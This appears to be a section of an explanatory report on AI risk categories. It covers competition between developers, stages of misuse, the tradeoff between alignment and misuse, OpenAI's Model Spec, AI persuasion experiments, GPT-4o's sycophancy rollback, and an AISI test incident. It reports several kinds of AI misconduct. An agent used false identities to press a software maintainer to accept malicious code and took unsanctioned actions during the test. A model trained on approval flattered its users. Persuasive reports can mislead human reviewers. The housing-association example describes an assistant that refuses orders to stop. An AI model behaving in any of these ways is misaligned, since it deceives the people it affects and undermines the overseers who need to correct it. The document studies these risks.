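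In DeepMind's scheme, the crash looks like a mistake because there was no adversary. The usual remedy for mistakes is testing, but the engineers already knew that the brake was off. If one asks why they turned it off, the crash looks structural and calls for a different remedy.

Under the repository's scheme, the cause could be either the engineers' decision or the car's failure to brake. If it is the engineers' decision, the harm is classified as human-caused and unintentional. It is also classified as pre-deployment, because Uber was still testing the car and the repository counts a system as deployed when end users have it. Only about 3% of the classified risks have this combination.

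All three answers are correct. A lawyer deciding whom to sue needs to know about the engineers' decision, and an engineer designing the next car needs to know that its brake must stay enabled. But a regulator who read only "malfunction" might order better vision software, which would not have saved the victim.

### Risks that interact without sharing a cause

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of possible routes to human extinction or permanent loss of power, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) distinguish misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They argue that these need not share the same causes or require the same safeguards. A misaligned system may act strategically and escape weak containment, while misuse may involve a system with very little autonomy. Organisational failure may come from divided responsibility, without any clever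 behaviour by the AI.

They accept that the routes interact. For example, competitive pressure may weaken safeguards against misuse, and dependence on AI may leave people with fewer ways to intervene. But they deny that these interactions justify a single equation for all AI risk.

One safeguard may stop a disaster that depends on two failures but not other disasters that need only one of them. For example, if a drunk driver crashes on a wet road, and the crash required both the alcohol and the wet road, then either better drainage or a police check would have prevented it. But drainage would do nothing about drunk drivers who crash on dry roads.

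Sienicki and Sienicki do offer one idea that covers every route, the capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do that matters to the world at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt it. The gap between them, G, widens when C_AI grows faster than C_control. G seems to express the one-problem view, but it is meant as conceptual shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed measure. Control may still be sufficient while the gap widens, or already insufficient while it stays constant.

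Adding all forms of control into one total also loses information. Suppose a company doubles the staff who watch its agents but stops checking who its customers are. Its total might rise while it becomes easier for criminals to misuse its models. The company needs at least two figures, one for each task, to see both changes.

Separate causes do not make the risks statistically independent. Two risks may have mostly different causes and still happen together because of a shared condition, such as a weak regulator. Sienicki and Sienicki consider three final outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment) and warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each one to get the chance of avoiding all three. For example, if the chance of avoiding each of two disasters is 90%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if they are independent,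 90% if they always happen together and 80% if they never do.

The analysis is entirely conceptual and includes no probability estimates. It says that risks "need not" share a cause, but they may still share one in practice. It shows that interaction between risks does not imply a common cause, though competition could still be one.

### Competition as a common cause

Epidemiologists sometimes ask what share of lung cancers would disappear if nobody smoked. One can similarly ask what share of an AI risk would disappear if developers weren't racing each other. If the probability of some harm is P with a race and P₀ without one, the share due to the race is (P − P₀)/P. For example, if ending the race cut a risk from 10% to 4%, the race's share would be 60%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so arguments about the race's share depend on what companies have done and on reasoning about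 what they would do without a race.

The clearest recent example of competition weakening a safeguard is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, which dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses can therefore depend on a rival's progress, even though that progress does nothing to make Anthropic's model safer. But dropping the pledge does not show that any particular model became more dangerous.

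In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make the same commitment. Coordination, unlike admitting evaluators, requires a company's competitors to take part. This fits the structural account, in which one company's restraint may change little if the others carry on.

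Evidence from the same month counts against a simple version of that account. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI held the model back despite having the same competitors as before, so competition evidently does not decide every release.

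One possible reason is that companies bear the cost of some failures. Krueger's argument depends on harm to outsiders. When customers bear the harm, competition can make products safer, as it does when parents pay extra for a better child seat. A business may switch suppliers after an AI agent deletes its records. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using AI can't do that, because she was never the AI company's customer. Competition may therefore push developers to neglect precautions against misuse more than precautions against unreliable agents.

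If developers stopped racing each other, the risk from self-improvement would probably change the most. A developer that fears a rival has a strong reason to let its current model build the next one before staff have checked the work, because it may lose its lead during a week of checking. A developer without rivals would still want to use the model to save on salaries, but it could wait for the checks.

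Long-horizon autonomy would remain even with a single supplier, because customers buy agents to spend less time on supervision. If Work was right about autonomous weapons, though, an agreement that both sides kept would remove the main reason for militaries to adopt them.

The effect of competition between AI developers on manipulation depends on the source of the manipulation. Feedback that rewards a system for convincing its evaluators would still encourage it to manipulate them if there were only one developer in the world, though that developer would have more time to notice. Removing competition would have less effect on a propagandist who uses a model to deceive voters, because his reasons have nothing to do with the AI market.

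Most misuse would remain for the same reason. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that even AGI aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A slower market might give developers time to vet customers and protect their models from theft, but it would not stop criminals from using publicly released models they have already downloaded, or end espionage between governments.

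Ending a race between companies might also leave some of the pressure inside them. The Uber engineers worried about competitors, but also about their own chief executive and the future of their unit. A company without rivals can still set deadlines, cut budgets and reward the team that shows the most progress. If these pressures matter as much as competition does, regulators would need to protect staff who want to keep safety measures in place, however many AI companies there are.

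## Misuse and why better control can make it worse

A fraudster or a foreign spy has a motive before he uses an AI system, but the system changes how much he can do. Misuse has five stages: a person forms the intent, gains access to a system, finds it capable of helping, gets past its safeguards and causes the harm. Someone can interrupt misuse at each stage, usually a different person or organization each time, and better control of the AI system itself helps at only some of the stages.

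### From intent to harm

Police and courts reduce the intent to misuse AI by making people fear arrest, but this deters some misusers more than others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes culprits ranging from politically motivated individuals and criminals to spyware vendors and suspected state-sponsored groups. A criminal may worry about prison, but a country's police won't arrest its own intelligence officer for breaking into a foreign ministry as part of his job.

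Developers can control access to their models by checking who their customers are, reserving some models for approved users and protecting every model from theft. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI launched a model that finds software weaknesses for approved security professionals, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. But checking customers doesn't stop someone who is using an honest customer's account. Hackers whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to release it, stole an AI access key from one of their targets and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

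Capability matters because an AI system adds to the danger only if misusers can do better with it than they could without it. Anthropic calls this difference uplift and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. In biology, the need for laboratory work may limit uplift. According to The Straits Times, a 2025 report by RAND, a US policy research organisation, said that turning an AI system's advice into a working biological weapon would still take expertise and physical laboratory work.

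In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the group with LLMs completed the whole sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without.

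The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with an LLM and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with LLMs lowering a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubling them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into virologists, but weak evidence about trained biologists or the stronger models of 2026.

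An agent that can write a computer attack can often run it too, with no laboratory work in between. Anthropic reports that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarizes this as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". If that is right, AI mostly increases the speed and scale of attacks, and people who previously lacked staff gain the most.

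Once a misuser has access to a capable system, the developer can still train it to refuse harmful requests, screen requests with separate programs, and close misusers' accounts. These safeguards depend on one another. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and a hacker keeps rephrasing his, each time with an independent 1% chance of success. His chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 87% after 200. Refusals delay him, but the delay helps little unless somebody notices and bans him in that time.

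Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and its investigators identified them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, about 560 accounts, used AI to build offensive tools. Because the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, we can't use it to estimate how many Anthropic missed.

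At the last stage, preventing harm is up to the victims and those who protect them. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a company can keep backups out of a thief's reach. Sometimes the harm does not occur, as when a network of fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles with Claude's help but, according to Anthropic, attracted little engagement from real users. But defenders often have very little time. In one breach of a software company, the hackers went from first entry to bulk theft within hours. Banning them the next day would have been too late to protect that company, though it would have protected their next victim.

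### A loop that works as intended

Check Point Research, a security firm's research arm, recorded an attack on nine Mexican government agencies in which one attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Straits Times, the attacker gave the systems tasks and left them to work out the steps. The attack compromised about 400 million tax, health, electoral and other records between December 2025 and February 2026.

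In this case the attacker was the controller, and his control loop worked. The problem was his goal, so an engineer would have found nothing in the loop to repair.

In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, AI did much of the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the systems had stolen. A group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work in one part of the operation. People also directed the 2025 espionage campaign.

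These cases are reasonable evidence that misusers can keep control of capable systems through long operations, but they don't show how often that happens. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found and warns that they aren't typical. Such a report would be less likely to include attackers whose AI systems strayed from the task and achieved nothing.

The developer has its own control loop, for controlling how customers use the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they learn to strengthen the safeguards. This loop can fail while the attacker's works. A more reliable model may widen that gap, because a model that loses its place halfway through a task hinders hackers as much as honest programmers.

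### Aligned with whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this point into a general argument about AGI, which they define as AI superior to people in virtually all cognitive capacities, a stronger definition than some others use. A misaligned AGI might try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. The usual remedy is to align it, but an AGI that reliably pursues some people's goals gives those people an enormous advantage over everyone else.

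The argument begins with the alignment target, called A. Suppose A is the board of a fishing company whose AI system plans and runs the fleet. A village lives off the same bay, and nobody in the village belongs to A. If the system serves only A's goals, it gives the villagers' interests no weight, and nothing in those goals limits how badly it may treat them, so it could empty the bay. The damage from a trawler fleet is limited to the bay, but an AGI could be powerful enough to dominate all of humanity, so a small group that controlled one could harm everyone outside it in the same way.

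Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count most cases of this sort as misuse, even if the board never meant to ruin anyone. The argument also works under a narrower definition of misuse that requires intent to harm, since a board that wanted to drive the villagers out could tell the system to do so.

A system is statically aligned with A if its goals match A's now, even if A's goals later change. It is dynamically aligned if it keeps up with those changes. Suppose the fishing system starts with a moderate catch plan that the board approves. If the board wants to take every fish the next year, a statically aligned system sticks to the moderate plan and saves the bay, while a dynamically aligned one helps to empty it. If a disease instead kills half the fish and the board wants to stop fishing, the dynamically aligned system stops, but the statically aligned one continues with last year's plan and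 does the damage itself.

Static alignment makes it harder to carry out long, deliberate plans for misuse, because the misuser can't count on the system to follow him from one step to the next. It can also decay into misalignment. Dynamic alignment avoids that decay but allows more sophisticated misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current training produces static or dynamic alignment. Teaching a model to follow whatever instruction it gets seems to produce dynamic alignment, while teaching it a set of preferences collected once from human raters seems to produce static alignment.

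In principle, the conflict disappears if A includes every being whose interests count morally, because nobody is then left outside A for the system to ignore. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use this possibility to reject the simpler claim that aligned AGI is by definition open to misuse. Alignment also comes in degrees, so some level of it might prevent a takeover without giving anyone a reliable weapon. But partial alignment could also produce a system that is obedient enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still escapes control in the end.

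A system aligned with everyone is harder to build than to describe. The board wants more fish and the village wants the board to take fewer, so a system aligned with both needs a way to settle the dispute, and whoever chooses the method gains power over the result. Someone must also keep the system aligned with everyone once it is built. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's main practical worry is that other people can realign such a system with themselves.

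### The techniques that make it easier

Most of today's language models learn how to respond from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure works the same way whatever the raters prefer, so if they preferred convincing lies, the model would learn to lie convincingly.

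Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask who could misuse each of several techniques. The answer depends largely on what access to the model the technique requires.

| Technique | How it works | Access required | Why it can help a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human preferences shape the model's behaviour. | Permission to train the model further | The misuser can reward the behaviour he wants. |
| Constitutional AI | Another AI model gives the feedback, guided by written principles. | Permission to train the model further | It lowers the barrier to shaping a model, including a harmful one. |
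| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest. | The model's internal workings | The same method can make the model less honest. |

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its methods have a dual use. Anyone with a copy of a model, whether published or stolen, can use all the techniques in the table. Ordinary users have less access, but they can still try to get around a model's limits with prompts, and a more helpful model is more useful to them if they succeed.

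Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that influential alignment techniques probably raise the chance of catastrophic misuse, to the extent that they work. Without any alignment, someone trying to misuse a powerful system could neither predict nor direct it. They call the matter speculative, and they examined only a few techniques in a young field.

### Training for harmlessness

One reply is that developers also train models to be harmless. In a common scheme, a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, where "harmless" means refusing dangerous requests even when the user wants an answer and the answer is true. In terms of targets, harmlessness training widens A, so that the model gives some weight to the villagers when a board member is typing.

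Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that training models to refuse harmful requests offsets some of the risk of misuse, but they doubt that it offsets enough. Users regularly find ways around refusals, partly because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and a cleverly worded request can exploit this. Someone who can train the model further can remove its refusals cheaply. They also argue that a system without training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even if it had no harmlessness training either.

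That last comparison is a doubtful guide to policy. A raw model that ignores instructions is hard to misuse, but it is also a poor product, so companies will train their models to be helpful whatever safety researchers do. The realistic alternative to a helpful and harmless model is therefore one trained only to be helpful, which would be easier to misuse. So the tradeoff may be real for alignment as a whole while one part of alignment, training for harmlessness, reduces misuse. The reduction is largest for casual misusers and smallest for thieves, spies and anyone with a copy of the model.

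The record of misuse is also mixed. The people in Anthropic's report got help from Claude models despite the company's safeguards. But Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it says Mythos's safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may be why it found none, but misusers may also have had less access to these models or escaped notice.

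More robust models would help against misuse. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. It makes existing behaviour more stable without giving anyone a new way to steer the system, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct route from robustness research to a misuse disaster. They do note an indirect danger, which is that nobody can redirect a perfectly robust system if developers give it the wrong goals.

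### Two assistants

A housing association might use an AI assistant to write to its tenants. The manager could have an assistant that always obeys, or one that refuses some orders. Four situations show the difference.

| Situation | Always obeys | Refuses some orders |
|---|---|---|
| The manager orders false debt notices to frighten tenants into leaving. | It sends them. | It refuses, if it recognises that they are false. |
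| A thief takes over the manager's account and orders the same thing. | It sends them. | It refuses, on the same condition. |
| The manager orders a lawful but unpleasant notice. | It sends it. | It may refuse by mistake. |
| The assistant is sending wrong notices, and the manager orders it to stop. | It stops. | It may carry on, if it wrongly believes that stopping would do harm. |

An obedient assistant carries out harmful orders as readily as good ones, so the risk of misuse depends on who gives the orders. Obedience reduces the risk from misalignment, because the user can correct a fault as soon as she notices it, but it doesn't remove that risk. If a property manager tells the assistant to reduce unpaid rent by Friday, it might threaten tenants who owe nothing, and she can stop it only after the first one complains.

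The refusing assistant blocks some misuse, but its refusals are only as good as its judgement. In the last situation, the refusal itself causes the harm. An assistant that has a mistaken idea of harm and habitually acts on it is a misaligned system that resists correction, which is what alignment researchers fear.

An assistant could refuse a task but always accept an order to stop. It would then refuse to write the false notices and still stop sending the wrong ones when told to. This looks better than either of the simple designs, because stopping a letter rarely requires the assistant to harm anyone. There are exceptions, such as an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation, where an order to stop could itself be misuse.

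Retraining is the harder problem. Researchers call a system corrigible if people can correct it from outside. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that whoever can correct a system can also repurpose it. If the manager can have the assistant retrained, she can remove its refusals and then order her false notices. An AGI that resisted all such changes might be very hard to misuse, but nobody could fix it if its goals were wrong. The housing association could leave retraining to the developer and let the manager only assign tasks and stop them. That would protect the tenants from the manager, but they would have to trust the developer, who would hold the greater power.

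### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI divides power in roughly this way in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both the boundaries and the application. The company revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

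OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, but does not equate it with literal obedience. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

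Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news article, gives an example in which the values conflict. A traveller tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. Customer service replies that only bereaved passengers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the traveller is willing to pay. It accepts the traveller's aim but refuses one means of reaching it, which protects the airline and keeps the traveller informed.

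According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised Spec also has a new section that requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report its disagreements instead of acting on them. The Spec's absolute limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, are unchanged. The intended model is therefore close to the assistant that may decline a task but accepts an order to stop. It also combines both kinds of alignment, since it follows users' changing wishes within limits they cannot change.

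OpenAI can change them, however, so they bind the company only as long as its policy stays the same. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version, Mowshowitz warned that anyone with access to the top-level rules could direct such a system toward any objective. This is Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's concern about designers, applied to a real company.

A broader alignment target is one possible answer, but OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. That is a fair objection to giving a company so much influence, but without the broader target, protection for people outside the chain of command depends on what the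 boundaries mention and how well the model foresees harm.

Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's constitution, also includes firm prohibitions. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety* mentions strict limits on conversations about developing biological weapons. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as relying more on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic more on character and virtue. Rules make refusals easier to predict and check. Character may prevent harms that no rule covers, but relying on it makes more depend on whether training has produced the character the company wanted.

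OpenAI also changed its list of what can go wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the old list contained misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one contains manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. OpenAI has thus merged misalignment with ordinary mistakes and kept misuse apart from both. Mowshowitz would rather keep misaligned goals and execution errors separate. But the new list is useful for an assistant deciding whether to obey, because it distinguishes harm that comes from whoever gave the order from faults in the assistant itself, for which the assistant should accept correction.

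According to CNA, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, so the document shows how one developer is trying to balance the two risks but not how well it succeeds.

### Measures outside the model

The tradeoff supports the separate-problems view more strongly than the fact that misuse and misalignment have different remedies, because it means a remedy for misalignment can make misuse worse. Someone who treated both as "insufficient control" and funded more steerable models might lower the risk of misalignment while raising the risk of misuse.

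Measures outside the model are less likely to have this effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for changes that reduce one risk without increasing the other. Their candidates include less racing between developers, independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on customers' identities. An outside assessor can test whether a model resists its operators and whether it helps criminals, and finding one problem does not create the other. Each measure may still help far more with one risk than the other, as customer checks do with misuse.

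Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is a harder case. It lets outsiders with little money study the model and look for signs of misalignment, and it makes it less likely that a few companies or governments will hold all the power. But it also lets anyone who wants to misuse the model get a copy and remove its refusals.

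## Manipulation of overseers and of the public

A model can manipulate people without anyone wanting it to, so measures against misuse cover only part of this risk. A propagandist may use AI to deceive voters. A company may train its model on users' approval and end up with one that flatters them. An agent may lie to someone whose help it needs to finish a task. These cases differ in who, if anyone, intends the manipulation and in which part of the control loop fails.

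| Route | Who intends what | What fails in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to sway the public. | The person intends the influence, and often the harm. | His own loop works. The developer fails to notice or stop him, and nobody is in charge of what the public believes. |
| Training on approval teaches a model to please. | The developer wants a useful model and the users want good answers. Nobody intends the flattery. | The feedback: approval goes up while the answers get worse. |
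| An agent deceives someone to finish its task. | The operator intends only the task. | The command sets no limit on the means, and the deceived person acts on a false picture. |

### AI against expert persuaders

How much AI adds to the danger from propagandists depends on how well it persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

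In three of the experiments, each participant had a written conversation with a randomly assigned partner. The partner was either an AI model or a person, and argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

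The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash prizes. In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than AI's, and it was still 4.1 points smaller after coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, had an effect 5.9 points smaller than AI's.

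AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This correlation doesn't show whether each claim persuades a little or a long list simply makes a case look strong.

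False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell the difference. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and participants' sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

Persuasion is not always manipulation, however. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, distinguishes using facts to help people choose in their own interest from exploiting their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. By that standard, someone who changes her mind after hearing 37 relevant and accurate facts has not been manipulated. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an ability that a persuader can use in either way.

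Google DeepMind has tried to measure harmful manipulation directly. King describes nine studies with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, in which researchers told models to manipulate participants on topics such as investments and food supplements. Success in one field did not predict success in another, and the models did worst on health. A single score for "manipulativeness" could therefore mislead a regulator. The models used manipulative tactics most when researchers explicitly asked for them, which suggests that a malicious user adds to the danger.

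The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

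These results show that AI can beat experts at persuading strangers in writing, but not that it can swing an election. The participants were paid, whereas a voter can close the window after one message. The experiments did not cover speech or persuasion between friends, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people may matter more than persuading each of them well. The fake news network in Anthropic's misuse report, for example, produced thousands of articles that few real people engaged with.

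### A model that learned to please

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

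OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains models by reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose a user asks whether to spend his savings on a doubtful business. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward, the frank answer wins:

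0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, against 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8

If each counts for half, the frank answer gets 6 and the flattering one 7, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the answers and the user's tastes have not changed.

OpenAI's checks before release had a related weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But a model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval, so this test was not independent of the training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to back them up. It released the update because the users' reactions were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

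*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user who asks about a doubtful business might give the answer a thumbs-up the day he gets it, and he may not learn that the advice was bad until he has lost his savings.

OpenAI kept control of GPT-4o in the sense that it could still correct or stop the model, but the feedback that should have revealed the problem earlier failed. Staff noticed the problem over the weekend after the release, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

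### When the overseer is the one persuaded

A persuasive AI system can give a misleading report and also impair the judgement of the person who reads it. It can leave out a problem and supply convincing reasons not to look further. A faulty gauge gives an operator false information but leaves her able to doubt it. If the reactor feels hot and the gauge reads low, she can send for another gauge.

This matters because developers often count human review as a second safeguard behind automated tests. Suppose the tests miss 10% of dangerous changes to a company's code, and a reviewer misses 10% of those that reach him. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, 1% of dangerous changes get through. If the model writes such reassuring explanations that the reviewer misses half of the dangerous changes that reach him, 5% get through. If he approves everything with a good explanation, 10% get through,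 the same as with no reviewer, although the company's records still list review as a safeguard.

The damage can also grow over time if the reviewer's verdicts serve as training data, because each persuasive mistake he approves rewards the model for making such mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback had this effect, making systems more convincing without making them more correct.

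The fact that persuasion fades does little to protect oversight, because an agent seeking approval for its code needs the reviewer to stay convinced only until he approves it, whereas a propagandist needs voters to stay convinced until election day. However, a reviewer can run the code, while participants who chatted about UK policy had to rely mostly on what they were told. Hackenburg and colleagues did not study reviewers, so it is unclear how far their results apply to oversight.

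### An agent and a software maintainer

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent deceived real people outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried in July to get malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities to press a maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the project, to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

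AISI had given the agent a cybersecurity challenge and never told it to deceive anyone. It considered the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. AISI had thought it unnecessary to forbid this sort of deception in models with alignment training.

The test ran 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so these figures are not a rate of manipulation. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agent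 believed it was in a fictional test.

The case is still good evidence that an agent can attempt deception when no person intends it, but weaker evidence that such attempts succeed, because this one failed. In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Mitchell (2026) reports that security specialists warned about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. A second maintainer would help if he examined the code himself, but not if he approved it because what appeared to be several strangers had vouched for it.

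### Why institutions file it in different places

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it measures before releasing a model. Under its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI holds that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now handles the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

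Outsiders disagreed about the change. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk such as help with a biological weapon. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the company's old threshold for critical risk, content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest.

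The later experiments partly support both sides. AI now persuades better than experts, as the critics feared, but its effect of about 13 points, which shrinks to two, is far below that old threshold. A shift of two points could still decide a close election, but OpenAI's definition would not cover that harm because it counts deaths, injuries and money.

Google took the opposite approach in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a warning level for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. They justified the addition by citing the company's research on how AI manipulates people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that the company had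 developed new tests for this capability. So Google thinks it can begin to measure manipulation before release, which OpenAI doubts.

The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as a separate risk, so OpenAI has to address it in a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes. These harms are a reason to list manipulation even if it kills nobody. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no severity levels for the risk, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

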